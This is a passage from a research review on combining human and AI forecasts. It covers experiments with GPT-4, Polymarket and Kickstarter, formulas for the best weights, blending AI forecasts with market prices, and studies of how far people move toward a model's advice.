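Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?*, scored GPT-4 on its own. They asked people to predict 24 results from a large study of how observers judge men and women who express anger at work. The results were not yet public, so GPT-4 could not have learned them in training.

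The experiment ran at the University of Auckland in September and October 2023, with 223 people from the university's pool of study volunteers. Everyone first made forecasts unaided. Then 116 of them could consult a GPT-4 chatbot and revise, while the other 107 could search the internet but not use AI. Internet search is a better control than a weakened chatbot because it is what people would otherwise use.

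The experiment measured the average squared error of people's predicted effect sizes. With GPT-4, the median person's error fell from 0.27 to 0.23, a statistically significant improvement (p = 0.0046). With internet search, it fell from 0.30 to 0.28, which was not a significant improvement. The difference between the two improvements was also not significant (p = 0.11), so the experiment doesn't establish that GPT-4 was the better tool.

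GPT-4 alone had a median error of 0.09 over 50 runs, matching the median of 119 researchers who had forecast the same results. People who could consult GPT-4 had an error of 0.23, and closed only about a fifth of the gap between their own first attempts and GPT-4's forecasts. They showed augmentation, since they did better with the model than without it, but not complementarity, since they did much worse than the model alone. However, Lippert and colleagues wrote the prompt for GPT-4's own forecasts, and participants who phrased their questions differently may have received worse answers.

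The results would have been different with GPT-3.5, a model one generation older. Its predictions had almost no correlation with the real results, and its median error was 0.19. People who relied on it completely would not have known which effects were large, but they would still have made smaller errors than most participants did without help.

Averaging people's forecasts narrowed the gap with GPT-4. The chatbot group's averaged first forecasts had a correlation of 0.92 with the real results, against 0.89 for the average of GPT-4's runs. The crowd could tell which effects would be larger but misjudged their sizes, with a squared error of 0.13 against GPT-4's 0.03. After people revised their forecasts with the chatbot, the crowd's error fell to 0.08.

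### Markets where researchers trade against software

*Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) reports experiments from April 2023. Tatiana Chakravorti and colleagues ran small prediction markets on whether a published finding would hold up when other scientists repeated the study. In the hybrid markets, researchers from the relevant field traded for 12 hours alongside software agents, which were trained on the outcomes of 402 earlier replications and were not language models. Other markets had only agents. The team tested 30 claims, five in each of six fields, and ran human-only markets for the 15 claims in economics, sociology and psychology.

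Chakravorti and colleagues conclude that the hybrid markets consistently matched or beat both alternatives. Their data don't support this for the human-only markets. In psychology the hybrid market's average error was 0.523, against 0.378 for people alone. In sociology the hybrid did better, at 0.424 against 0.536, and in economics the two were level. For the 15 claims together, the closing prices work out to these Brier scores:

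| Market | Brier score, 15 claims |
|---|---|
| People only | 0.244 |
| Always answering 50% | 0.250 |
| People and agents | 0.258 |
| Agents only | 0.262 |

All the scores are close to 0.25, the Brier score from forecasting 50% every time, so none of the markets was much use, and 15 claims are too few to rank them. The agents were poor partners because they barely distinguished between claims. All 30 agent-only markets closed between 61% and 76%, so the agents predicted success every time, but only 17 findings replicated. Over all 30 claims, adding people improved the Brier score only from 0.249 to 0.246.

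### The Polymarket pilot

*Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* describes a pilot by Vivienne Ming, the most recent forecasting experiment and the only one with a model from late 2025. Ming recruited adults in Berkeley, California, by flyer. Each three-person team answered ten questions drawn from a pool of 30 live Polymarket contracts that resolved between November 2025 and January 2026. Team members worked together, but each entered their own forecast. Twelve teams had no AI, and each of the other 14 had GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Pro, or one of two small open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3. Each model also answered all 30 questions alone.

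The table gives Ming's results on the 0 to 1 scale. The average for everyone with a model weights Ming's three groups of users by size.

| Forecaster | People | Brier score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket price | | 0.035 | |
| Cyborgs | 9 | 0.038 | 0.035 to 0.041 |
| GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Pro alone, each | | 0.046 | |
| Average of the four models alone | | 0.055 | |
| Automators | 24 | 0.104 | 0.097 to 0.110 |
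| Everyone with a model | 42 | 0.136 | |
| People without a model | 35 | 0.147 | 0.144 to 0.150 |
| Validators | 9 | 0.317 | 0.206 to 0.427 |

In the pilot, the Cyborgs, who reasoned back and forth with the model, beat all four models. The Validators, who used the model to check their own guesses, did worse than people without AI and worse than someone who always answered 50%.

However, Ming sorted people into these styles afterwards rather than assigning them, so the Cyborgs may have been people who would have forecast well anyway. The nine Cyborgs scored higher than other model users on curiosity, intellectual humility, perspective-taking and reasoning ability. Ming acknowledges that the pilot can't separate the effect of the style from the effect of the person, and calls the comparison descriptive. The pilot did control who had a model, and the difference between those two groups was small.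 People with a model averaged 0.136 and people without one 0.147, while the models alone averaged 0.055.

The nine Cyborgs also provide less evidence than nine independent forecasters would. People worked in teams of three, so the nine could have come from as few as three teams. Teammates who discuss the same ten questions will tend to be right and wrong together, but Ming's significance tests treat them as independent. Even with that assumption, the comparison between the Cyborgs and the average of the four models had a p-value of 0.06.

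The Cyborgs did slightly worse than the market on average, with a mean score of 0.038 against the market's 0.035 (lower is better), although Ming writes that they "matched or exceeded" it. The market's score falls right at the edge of their 95% interval, which is consistent with a near-tie but gives no reason to think they beat the market. The questions were live contracts with public prices, and Ming mentions nothing that would have stopped participants from looking those prices up. Participants who did so would have scored very close to the market. Ming plans to fix the time of each forecast relative to the market in a larger replication.

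Some of Ming's numbers look odd. Ming excluded one participant for a Brier score below zero, which is impossible for an average of squares and points to a scoring error. The 35 people without a model had very similar scores, with a standard deviation of about 0.009. Changing one forecast from 60% to 70% for an event that didn't happen would have moved a person's score by 0.013. Different teams had different questions, so a much wider spread would be normal. Ming notes that the variation within groups is low and inflates some effect sizes, but doesn't explain why it is low.

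Another 30 people worked with a "Socratic" model, the weakest of the open models, which had been retrained to ask questions instead of giving answers. The people whom Ming classed as would-be Automators scored 0.149 with it, about the same as people with no AI, which suggests that Automators in the main experiment had gained only by copying. Ming reports that 30% of this pool (nine of 30 people) became Cyborgs, against 21% (nine of 42) in the main experiment, and that these Cyborgs scored 0.042. Chance could easily produce that difference in percentages. Participants rated their satisfaction with the Socratic model at one or two out of ten.

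### Top forecasters with current models

No published experiment seems to have given professional forecasters or superforecasters a leading 2026 model and then scored the people alone, the model alone and the two together on the same questions. Good Judgment argues that superforecasters plus AI are better than either alone, but this is so far a position rather than an experimental result. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* found no gain from averaging human and model forecasts. It used a strong model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, but nobody in the study worked with a model live.

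Wilson reported that Metaculus's Pros and the best bots nearly tied in summer 2026. Since Pros now use language models too, this is the closest thing to a test with professionals. But no matching group of Pros worked unaided, so we can't tell what the models contributed, or whether the Pros would have fallen behind without them.

### Results from other kinds of task

There have been few forecasting trials, so the best evidence on how teams compare with their members comes from research on other tasks. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together, on tasks such as classifying images, predicting house prices and writing code.

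Such different tasks can be compared using Hedges' g, which is the difference between two groups' average performance divided by the typical spread within the groups. The teams beat people alone by 0.64, which puts the average team ahead of roughly three-quarters of people working alone. But on average the teams did worse, by 0.23, than whichever partner was better alone.

Teams tended to beat both the people and the AI working alone when the people were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI when the AI was better. People apparently improved the result when they knew enough to tell good advice from bad, and worsened it when they overruled an AI that was better than they were. The best AI forecasters are now more accurate than almost everyone who would use them, so most forecasting teams are in the group that tended to do worse than the AI. Teams also did worse on decisions than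 on tasks that involved creating something, and forecasting is much closer to a decision.

"The better partner" is a demanding benchmark because researchers identify it after seeing both scores. When people and AI are about equal, whichever got lucky becomes the standard, whereas a manager has to choose in advance. Choosing the benchmark afterward could account for part of a loss of 0.23, but probably not for the consistent losses in experiments where the AI was clearly ahead.

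The 2024 analysis mostly covered older kinds of AI, such as image classifiers. The October 2026 update covers only generative AI and an almost entirely different set of experiments. In it, Vaccaro and colleagues found that teams had a gain of 0.53 over people alone and a loss of 0.35 against the better partner alone. Teams in which people and AI did different parts of a task performed better than other teams, but the researchers warn that these teams may also differ in other ways. Results varied widely between experiments. About 94% of the variation in the comparison with the better partner reflects real differences between experiments rather than sampling noise, so the average is a poor guide to any particular team.

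In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) argue that the experiments were unfair to people. They reviewed the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that the typical experiment was a single session of about 30 tasks, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right, so participants couldn't learn when to trust the AI. In the ten papers that included feedback on outcomes, teams scored 0.12 relative to the better partner working alone, compared with −0.17 in the rest.

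The evidence that feedback goes with better results is suggestive, with a probability of 84%. The difference was clearer when the AI also explained its answers. In those cases, the score was 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without it, perhaps because a fluent explanation is persuasive whether or not the answer is correct. But none of the experiments gave feedback to some people and withheld it from others, so the studies with feedback may have had better results for other reasons.

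This advice is hard to apply to forecasting. Berger and colleagues note that feedback helps when it is quick and accurate but obstructs learning when it is delayed or noisy. In the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, the average question stayed open for 87 days, and a single outcome is little evidence of whether a 70% forecast was good. Training partly substituted for feedback in the competition. Benjamin and colleagues gave some users about half an hour of training in probability and in how to weigh a model's forecast against their own knowledge, while others read popular articles about forecasting. The trained users were about half a standard deviation more accurate afterwards, but the experiment didn't separate the effect of the probability lessons from that of the lessons on using the model.

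## When does combining human and AI forecasts beat the AI alone?

Combining a strong forecaster's prediction with a weaker one's can improve accuracy if the two make different mistakes. The losses that Vaccaro and colleagues found in human-AI teams may have occurred because people weighed the AI's advice badly or because they had nothing to add to it. A formula that gives each forecast its best possible weight removes the first problem, so it shows how much the human forecast adds.

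### The best weight for the weaker forecaster

Suppose a human and an AI estimate the same quantity, and both are unbiased, meaning that their errors average zero. The standard deviation, or typical size, of the errors is a for the AI and h for the human. The error correlation, r, measures how strongly the two tend to miss in the same direction on the same questions. It is 1 if their errors always move together, 0 if one's error doesn't help predict the other's, and negative if one tends to be too high when the other is too low.

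If the team gives the human's estimate a weight of w and the AI's a weight of 1 − w, the team's error is the same weighted average of the two errors. Its variance, which is the average squared error, is

variance = w²h² + (1 − w)²a² + 2w(1 − w)·r·a·h

With no weight on the human, this equals a², the variance of the AI alone. For a very small w, the terms in w² hardly matter, and what remains is

variance ≈ a² − 2w·a·(a − r·h)

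The variance falls below a² only if a is larger than r·h, which means

r < a / h

So the human deserves positive weight only if the error correlation is below the ratio of the AI's error size to the human's. If the human is the more accurate of the two, that ratio is above 1 and the human always deserves some weight. The weight that minimises the variance is

best w = (a² − r·a·h) / (a² + h² − 2r·a·h)

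Suppose an AI has an error size of 1.0, a human has an error size of 1.5, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5. The ratio of the AI's error size to the human's is 0.67, which is higher than the correlation, so including the human's forecast can help. The best human weight is 0.25 / 1.75, or about 14%, which cuts the error variance by about 4% compared with the AI alone. Equal weighting raises the variance by about 19%. Because the variance is quadratic in the human's weight, it returns to the AI's own level at twice the best weight, about 29% here. Above that weight, the combined forecast is worse than the AI's alone.

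The table repeats the calculation for other correlations, with the AI's own variance set at 1.00.

| Error correlation | Best human weight | Variance at that weight | Variance with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| 0.25 | 25% | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 14% | 0.96 | 1.19 |
| 0.67 | 0% | 1.00 | 1.31 |

When the correlation is above 0.67, averaging in the human's forecast does not improve on the AI's. The formula then gives the human a negative weight, which would mean moving the AI's forecast away from the human's. This can work in theory, because a human who makes the same mistakes as the AI, only larger, reveals which way the AI has erred. But a slightly wrong estimate of the correlation could make the forecast worse.

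When the human and the AI are equally accurate, the best weight is one half whatever the correlation r, and the variance of the average is (1 + r) / 2 times that of either forecast alone. Averaging therefore cuts the variance by 25% at a correlation of 0.5 and by 5% at 0.9. A superforecaster and one of the best AI forecasters of 2026 are probably about equally accurate, so a simple average should do no harm. An ordinary employee with the same AI is closer to the worked example, or worse off.

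### The same rule in Brier scores

Most forecasting questions have yes-or-no answers. Since the Brier score is itself a mean squared error, expanding the square gives an exact formula for the score of a weighted average:

team's score = w × human's score + (1 − w) × AI's score − w(1 − w) × D

D is the mean squared difference between the human's forecasts and the AI's. The first two terms average the two scores, which can only pull the team below the better forecaster. The last term is a bonus for disagreement. The human deserves positive weight only if

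D > human's score − AI's score

This version doesn't require either forecaster to be unbiased. If the AI scores 0.10 and the human 0.12, giving the human any weight can improve on the AI's score only if the mean squared difference between their forecasts is more than 0.02, which is a typical difference of about 14 percentage points. If the two are equally accurate, equal weighting improves the score by a quarter of the mean squared difference. That is 0.0025 when they typically differ by 10 points and 0.01 when they differ by 20.

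Error correlations on yes-or-no questions tend to be high because sensible forecasters all miss in the same direction when, for example, an event with a true probability of 10% happens. Adding a human forecast to the AI's can therefore still help when the correlation is high. If the AI scores 0.10 and the human 0.12, combining them helps as long as the correlation is below about 0.91.

### When nobody knows how good the AI is

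These formulas assume that the team knows the accuracy of both forecasters. Often it doesn't, because models change every few months and outcomes take time to arrive. A scientist choosing between experiments can ask a model to predict hundreds of results and compare its predictions with her own, but she won't know whether the model is right until she runs the experiments.

*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) works out what a person can guarantee when she is unsure how accurate the AI is. She knows her own accuracy and how closely the AI's predictions follow hers, but has only a range for how closely the AI's predictions follow the truth. She wants a rule that is never worse than ignoring the AI, whatever the true value in that range, and is sometimes better. The benchmark is the human alone, so the guarantee doesn't establish that the team beats the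 AI.

A human forecaster who knew the AI's quality exactly could gain from any information in its predictions that she didn't already have. Byun and Wilder prove that two conditions together guarantee a gain when she is uncertain about the AI's quality. The AI's predictions must have at least some minimum positive relationship with the truth, and its errors must be uncorrelated or negatively correlated with hers.

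The human forecaster gets this gain in three steps. She estimates the AI's prediction from her own forecast. She subtracts that estimate from the AI's actual prediction, which leaves the part her forecast doesn't explain. Then she moves her forecast slightly in the direction of this remainder, with the size of the step set for the worst AI she considers possible. If her errors and the AI's don't overlap, the remainder must on average point toward the truth. If they do, some of the apparent agreement between her and the AI comes from shared mistakes, and the remainder may contain no useful information.

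A guarantee is still possible with positively correlated errors, but only if

γ < δ × u

Here γ is the largest plausible covariance between the two sets of errors, δ is the smallest plausible covariance between the AI's predictions and the truth, and u is the share of the variation in outcomes that the human's forecasts don't explain. With δ at 0.3, a gain is guaranteed for γ up to 0.06 if a strong forecaster explains 80% of the variation, and up to 0.24 if a weak one explains 20%. A guaranteed gain requires either errors that don't overlap or a weak enough human, and Byun and Wilder describe the second case as a move toward automation. In their simulations with an error correlation of 0.8, the cautious rule beat the human alone only when the human's information was noisier than the AI's.

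### Measuring how similar the errors are

Byun and Wilder then measured the correlation between human and AI errors on real forecasts. They compared 7,383 human forecasts on 181 ForecastBench questions with GPT-5's, and human predictions of the results of 43 social science survey experiments with those of the smaller GPT-5-mini. The correlation was 0.96 on ForecastBench and 0.22 on the survey experiments.

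They also tried changing the prompt to get the models to make different mistakes. The table shows the correlations for the prompts whose results they report in full.

| Instruction to the model | ForecastBench | Survey experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast normally | 0.963 | 0.216 |
| Guess the human error and correct for it | 0.995 | 0.175 |
| Take the opposite view from typical forecasters | 0.498 | −0.338 |
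| Avoid its own earlier reasoning | 0.966 | 0.213 |
| Avoid a human forecaster's reasoning | 0.985 | |
| Ignore the background and resolution rules | 0.967 | |

Only the contrarian prompt made much difference, and the correlation turned negative in only one of the 12 combinations of prompt and dataset. In that case, combining the human and AI forecasts gave an error of 0.0049 on the survey experiments, against 0.0052 for the human forecasts alone after correction for systematic bias. That correction had already halved the human error from 0.0104, so it reduced error far more than adding the AI did.

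The ForecastBench correlation of 0.96 is hard to trust. Byun and Wilder report a mean squared error of 0.514 for the humans and 0.451 for GPT-5, both much worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) report an error of 0.111 for the superforecasters' median on the same benchmark in *AIA Forecaster*, a report on the investment firm Bridgewater's AI forecasting system. GPT-5's error also fell to 0.216 when the prompt asked for an "unreasonable prediction". Skilled forecasters don't produce numbers like these, so something may have gone wrong in matching the forecasts to the outcomes. The errors are probably still positively correlated, because yes-or-no questions make that almost unavoidable, but their true correlation is unclear.

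The best weights for combining human and AI forecasts on some topics may not suit others, so an organisation that estimates its weights on last year's economic questions can't assume that they suit this year's questions about wars. Byun and Wilder tested this by learning weights on some topics and applying them to a topic they had left out. For survey experiments on attitudes to immigration, the squared error was about six times as large as with weights learned on that topic. On ForecastBench, weights from other topics did better on two of the four topics and worse on the other two.

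### Thirty Kickstarter projects

*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* provides the clearest case of a human adding nothing to an AI's forecasts. In the autumn of 2025, about 20 language models, 346 managers and three investors with MBA training judged 30 technology projects that were still raising money on Kickstarter, a crowdfunding site. Everyone worked from the same anonymous summaries of about 500 words. The models compared every pair of projects twice, once in each order, and the managers together made the same 870 comparisons. Each investor ranked all 30 projects on camera, without help from a computer.

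The researchers scored each ranking by how well it correlated with the projects' final order by money raised, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is what chance would produce. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model, scored 0.74. The best investor scored 0.45 and the worst 0.04, while the managers' combined ranking scored 0.19. Averaging Gemini's ranking with the best investor's gave 0.67, and no pairing of a human with a model beat Gemini alone.

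These averages weighted the human and AI rankings equally. A rough calculation, which treats the ranks as ordinary measurements, suggests that even with a smaller human weight, the combination would have barely improved on Gemini alone. The drop from 0.74 to 0.67 implies that the investor's ranking had a correlation of about 0.58 with Gemini's, the top of the range the study reports between investors and leading models. At that correlation, the best possible weight would have raised Gemini's 0.74 by less than 0.01. Equal weights would have helped only if the correlation had been below about 0.3.

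The experiment's design made such independence hard to find. Everyone saw the same text, written by GPT-5, and nobody could call a supplier, check the founders' records or read the backers' comments. Such information may be an investor's main advantage over a model. The result applies well to screening standard applications and less well to forecasters with their own sources.

The best human partner for the AI also depends on whether the goal is to find the few big successes or to rank all the projects well. The managers' ranking was barely better than chance overall, but their top five projects raised 85% as much money as the true top five, against 50% for the best investor's. The researchers scored the human-AI combinations by rank correlation, which gives no extra credit for finding the winners. With only 30 projects, small differences between combinations could be luck.

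### Letting confidence set the weight

A fixed weight treats the human as equally useful on every question. Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, let the weight vary with confidence. In their test, 171 neuroscientists and three sizes of Llama 2 (2023) saw two versions of a published study's abstract, one real and one with altered results, and tried to pick the real one. The neuroscientists rated their own confidence. Each model chose the version whose wording it predicted better, and the size of the difference served as its confidence.

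The method turns each answer into a signed number. A human who is 80% of the way up the confidence scale for the first option contributes +80, and one who is equally confident in the second contributes −80. The model's number works in the same way. A regression then combines them:

evidence = b₀ + b₁ × human's number + b₂ × model's number

and converts the evidence into a probability for the first option. Yáñez and colleagues estimated the three coefficients on 99 of the 100 test cases, applied them to the remaining one, and repeated this for every case. If the model is nearly indifferent and the human is sure, the human's view dominates. On another question, the same human might hardly count.

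The models were slightly more accurate than the experts, but adding a human improved all seven possible teams of one, two or three models. The method worked because both humans and models were more often right when they were more confident, and because they found different cases hard. The task was a choice between two options, which is simpler than giving a probability for a future event. Yáñez and colleagues also chose models and test cases for which the gap between humans and AI was small, because a human might have nothing to add to a far stronger model. They expect this limit to matter more if models keep improving.

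Simple averaging also worked well with models of that generation. *Wisdom of the silicon crowd* (2024) reports that GPT-4 and Claude 2 became 17% to 28% more accurate after seeing the median human forecast. Averaging the human and machine forecasts was even more accurate, so the models hadn't made the best use of the human forecast. *Wisdom from Diversity* (2025), by Axel Abels and Tom Lenaerts, extends the idea of mixing people and language models from improving accuracy to reducing bias.

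An average can also be too cautious. Suppose a human and an AI both start at 50%, and each finds a separate piece of evidence that raises the probability to 80%. Their average is 80%, but someone with both pieces would multiply odds of 4 to 1 by 4 to 1 and arrive at 94%. Forecasters therefore often push a combined forecast away from 50%, which is called extremizing. Alur and colleagues extremize their system's forecasts by multiplying the logarithm of the odds by a fixed 1.73, which turns 80% into about 92%. On 498 ForecastBench questions, this adjustment improved the Brier score from 0.114 to 0.108.

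Extremizing makes sense only to the extent that the human and the AI have separate evidence. If both read the same news story, 80% was already the right answer, and 92% is overconfident. The correlation between their errors therefore affects how far to extremize the combined forecast as well as how much weight to give each side.

### Combining an AI with market prices

A prediction market's price is a convenient stand-in for human judgment because it combines the views of many traders, although some of them are now bots. Several studies have mixed an AI's forecasts with market prices and found conflicting results. The Brier formula explains most of these differences.

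Alur and colleagues tested their system on 322 actively traded markets about politics, economics and technology, with forecasts at five dates for each. They used a regression to find the best weights for the AI and market forecasts, scoring each question with weights learned on the others. They did the same for 76 market questions from ForecastBench. *ForecastGym* (2026) instead averaged four models' forecasts and blended them with the market's at two preset weights. The table gives *ForecastGym*'s results for the last forecasts in each question's history.

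| Test | AI's Brier score | Market's Brier score | AI's weight | Blend's Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alur and colleagues, traded markets | 0.126 | 0.111 | 33% | 0.106 |
| Alur and colleagues, ForecastBench | 0.075 | 0.097 | 87% | 0.079 |
| *ForecastGym* | 0.219 | 0.176 | 50% | 0.189 |
| *ForecastGym* | 0.219 | 0.176 | 20% | 0.179 |

On the traded markets, the AI was less accurate than the market, but a blend of the two beat both. The scores imply a mean squared difference of about 0.045 between the AI's forecasts and the prices, equivalent to about 21 percentage points. Because this is three times the accuracy gap of 0.015, the best weight on the AI is almost exactly one third, which matches the regression result. In a separate test of 1,750 forecasts for markets still open in August 2025, the system's mean squared difference from the price was similar, at 0.052.

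In *ForecastGym* the models were much further behind the market, by 0.043, but the blends' scores imply a mean squared disagreement between the models and the market of only about 0.034. Since the gap is larger than the disagreement, no positive weight on the models could have helped. The blend with the smaller AI weight came closer to the market's score because it contained more of the market. When *ForecastGym* counted forecasts from every stage of the questions, the 20% blend scored 0.200, nearly the same as the market's 0.199.

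In the ForecastBench row, by contrast, the AI was the stronger forecaster, and blending in the market made its forecast slightly worse. The AI had already seen the market price, which had improved its score on those questions from 0.085 to 0.075, so its forecast already included most of the information the market could add. The regression still gave the market a weight of about 14%, with a 95% interval of 0% to 58%. Even if 14% was exactly right, using it would have improved the score by less than 0.001, and the error from estimating the weight on only 76 questions evidently worsened the score by more than that.

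*Forecasting Future Language* (2026) reports a gain from mixing a model's forecast with the market price, but the test covered only historical data from markets on whether executives will use certain words in earnings calls. The model was told to evaluate the market's probability as a starting point, and its answer was then mixed with the price. A model that can read a company's past calls may have information that the price in a thinly traded market doesn't reflect.

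In the table, only the blend on the traded markets beat both the AI and the market. It improved on the market's score by about 4%. Its 1,610 questions came from only 322 markets over seven weeks, so they provide less independent evidence than 1,610 questions from separate markets would. An organisation that already has good market prices would gain a little from adding an AI of this quality, provided the AI's forecasts differ from the market's.

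### Another AI in the human's place

Xu and colleagues note that a weaker forecaster with uncorrelated errors can add more to a team than a stronger one that repeats what the team already has. A second AI can fill that role instead of a human.

In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) sorted 70 AI forecasters from ForecastBench into groups that had answered more than 1,000 of the same questions. They then combined pairs of models that were each weaker than the best model in their group. With weights learned on separate data, at least one such pair matched or beat the best model in 11 of the 16 groups. Each group had about 70 pairs on average, so there were many chances for one to do well by luck. In every group, at least one weaker pair came within 5% of the best model's Brier score. Adding more models did not reliably help.

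Similarly, in the Kickstarter experiment, the only pairing that beat Gemini 2.5 Pro alone was Gemini with GPT-5 Mini, at 0.77 against 0.74, and the difference was not statistically significant. Running a second model costs far less than an afternoon of an investor's time, so even if adding a human improves an AI's forecasts, it may not be worthwhile if adding another model would improve them as much.

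People would hold an advantage here if their errors differed from the AI's more than another model's do. Peng and colleagues cite evidence that this advantage may be shrinking. Jeddi and colleagues (2026) found that forecasts from more accurate models correlate more closely with those of human crowds. Some of this correlation is inevitable, because two forecasters who are both close to the truth will be close to each other, so it doesn't prove that they share mistakes. But closer forecasts still mean a smaller D, which reduces the possible gain from averaging.

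People can also make their forecasts less useful by consulting the AI first. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) describes AI assistance as a new kind of social influence, in which many people privately consult one authoritative source that is always available. Earlier research had shown that seeing other people's predictions can make a group's predictions less diverse and their average less accurate. If a hundred analysts ask the same chatbot before writing down a number, their forecasts share its errors, and averaging them doesn't remove those errors. Combining that average with the chatbot's own forecast then adds very little, even if each analyst knew something useful before asking.

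## Why do people lean on the model too much or too little?

People who see a model's forecast decide for themselves how much weight to give it, and in most experiments they move less than halfway toward it. That may be too little or too much, depending on how good the model is. A formula can instead weight the forecast according to the model's past scores.

### Weight of advice

Researchers usually ask a person for an estimate, show them some advice, and then ask for a final estimate. The weight of advice is the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the person moves:

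weight of advice = (final forecast − first forecast) / (advice − first forecast)

Suppose an analyst first puts an event at 30%, sees a model's forecast of 70%, and settles on 50%. She has moved 20 of the 40 points toward the model's forecast, so her weight of advice is 0.5. It would be 0 if she had ignored the model and 1 if she had adopted its forecast. The measure is erratic when the advice is close to the first estimate. If she had started at 30%, seen 31%, and moved to 33% because she remembered a news story, her weight of advice would have been 3. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) therefore counts values above 1 as 1 and values below 0 as 0.

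One question can't show whether 0.5 was the right weight. If the event happens, she should have gone all the way to 70%, and if it doesn't, she should have stayed at 30%. Over many questions, the Brier formula for a weighted average has a lowest point, which gives the best weight on the model:

best weight = 1/2 + (human's score − model's score) / (2D)

Here, the human's score is calculated from the first forecasts, and D is again the mean squared difference between the human's and the model's forecasts. The best weight is 1 if the formula gives more than 1, and 0 if it gives less than 0.

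Suppose the analyst's first forecasts score 0.15, the model scores 0.11, and D is 0.08, so their forecasts typically differ by about 28 points. The best weight on the model is 0.75, which would give her a score of 0.105. If she moves only 35% of the way to the model's forecasts, she scores 0.118, so she is under-relying on the model and would do better to copy it. If the model scores 0.19 instead, the best weight falls to 0.25. Moving halfway would then be over-reliance and would give her 0.15, the same score as her first forecasts.

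The average weight people give a model can look reasonable even when they rely on it too much for some questions and too little for others. For yes-or-no decisions, *From Text to Trust* (2025) defines overreliance as the share of the AI's wrong answers that a person accepts, and underreliance as the share of its right answers that the person rejects. These measures don't work well for probabilities, since a single forecast of 70% is neither right nor wrong.

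### How far people move

According to Logg and colleagues, people typically move 30% to 35% of the way toward another person's advice. Moving 50% would usually be better if the adviser is picked at random, because the adviser is then as likely to be right as they are.

In one experiment by Logg and colleagues, 202 people guessed someone's weight from a photograph and then saw the figure 163 pounds. Some were told that an algorithm had produced it, others that it was the average guess of earlier participants. The average weight of advice, meaning how far people moved from their first guess toward the figure, was 0.45 when it was attributed to an algorithm and 0.30 when it was attributed to people. The person in the photograph weighed 164 pounds, so both groups would have done best to adopt the figure. Logg and colleagues call this preference for algorithmic advice algorithm appreciation. They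 also found it when people forecast the chart positions of songs, although researchers they asked to predict the results had expected the opposite.

A more recent experiment found almost no preference between human and AI advice. Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, had 69 people on a university course play a city manager who forecasts quantities such as the number of applications for a grant. After a first forecast, players saw a number that supposedly came from the city's own AI system, a personal AI assistant, or a human expert, though the researchers had written all the numbers in advance. On average, players moved 0.38, 0.41 and 0.44 of the way toward the advice, respectively. A second method, which gives more influence to rounds where the advice was far from the first forecast, produced higher weights of 0.65, 0.55 and 0.55, so people probably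 moved proportionally further when the disagreement was large. These estimates are imprecise; the 95% interval for the city's AI is 0.42 to 0.79.

When players saw both AI recommendations together, they put a weight of only 0.35 on their own forecast. A second AI recommendation may therefore shift people's forecasts further even if it adds little new information.

The largest study of real forecasts found much less movement. In *Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters*, Abeliuk, Benjamin and colleagues (2020) analysed unpaid volunteers who used SAGE, the system from IARPA's Hybrid Forecasting Competition. Volunteers saw a statistical model's forecast before entering their own, so the researchers had to infer their initial estimates from a control group that saw only charts. If everyone moves toward the same number, the group's average shifts toward it and the spread of its forecasts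 shrinks. From the size of those changes, the researchers estimated that volunteers gave the model an average weight of 0.14. The variance of people's forecasts was 0.052 with the model and 0.073 without it, which by itself implies a weight of about 0.16.

| Experiment | Supposed or actual source | Average weight of advice |
|---|---|---|
| Logg and colleagues, guessing a weight | Algorithm | 0.45 |
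| Logg and colleagues, guessing a weight | Other people | 0.30 |
| Liu and Sinchaisri, city forecasts | City's AI system | 0.38 |
| Liu and Sinchaisri, city forecasts | Personal AI assistant | 0.41 |
| Liu and Sinchaisri, city forecasts | Human expert | 0.44 |
| Abeliuk and colleagues, geopolitical questions | Statistical model | 0.14 |

The forecasters' low trust in the model (0.14) was probably reasonable, even if it looks stubborn. In simulations based on their data, Abeliuk and colleagues found that more trust would have helped on questions where the model beat most people and hurt on the others, and that the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

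None of these studies used a language model's own forecasts. The closest is an experiment by Lippert and colleagues, in which participants were still much less accurate than GPT-4 after consulting it, so they relied on it too little.

Averages also hide people who don't revise their forecasts at all. *Effects of Hybridization on Trust in Forecasting Advice* (Himmelstein, 2022) reports that people revised their forecasts only about half the time, although the advice, which pooled many people's judgments, would have improved their accuracy on average. An average weight of 0.4 could describe a group in which half the people ignore the advice and the other half give it an average weight of 0.8.

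### When the number pulls too hard

Anchoring means that a final forecast stays too close to a number seen earlier. Psychologists have found that people adjust too little even from numbers they know to be arbitrary. For one SAGE question, participants forecast the exchange rate of the South Korean won on a date in June 2018. At first, those who saw the model's forecast and the control group, who didn't, made similar forecasts. Later the control group moved toward the right answer, while the others stayed closer to the model's forecast. Language models can do something similar, as Good Judgment pointed out about GPT-4.5 and market prices.

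Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output without checking it. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises research on this, including a 2012 review by Goddard and colleagues of clinical decision software. People skip the check more often when they have a lot on their minds. The paper argues that language models make the problem worse because their fluent explanations make the advice more credible. They also write in the same voice about every subject, so a user who doesn't know the subject has few clues about when the advice is unreliable. Forecasters also can't check a probability against anything until the question resolves.

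People also tend to change their estimates too much when a model flatly contradicts them. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, showed 377 US residents photographs of faces and asked for the probability that each person was over 21. An AI then classified each person as more likely over or under 21, and the participants could revise their answers. This produced 60,252 pairs of first and final answers.

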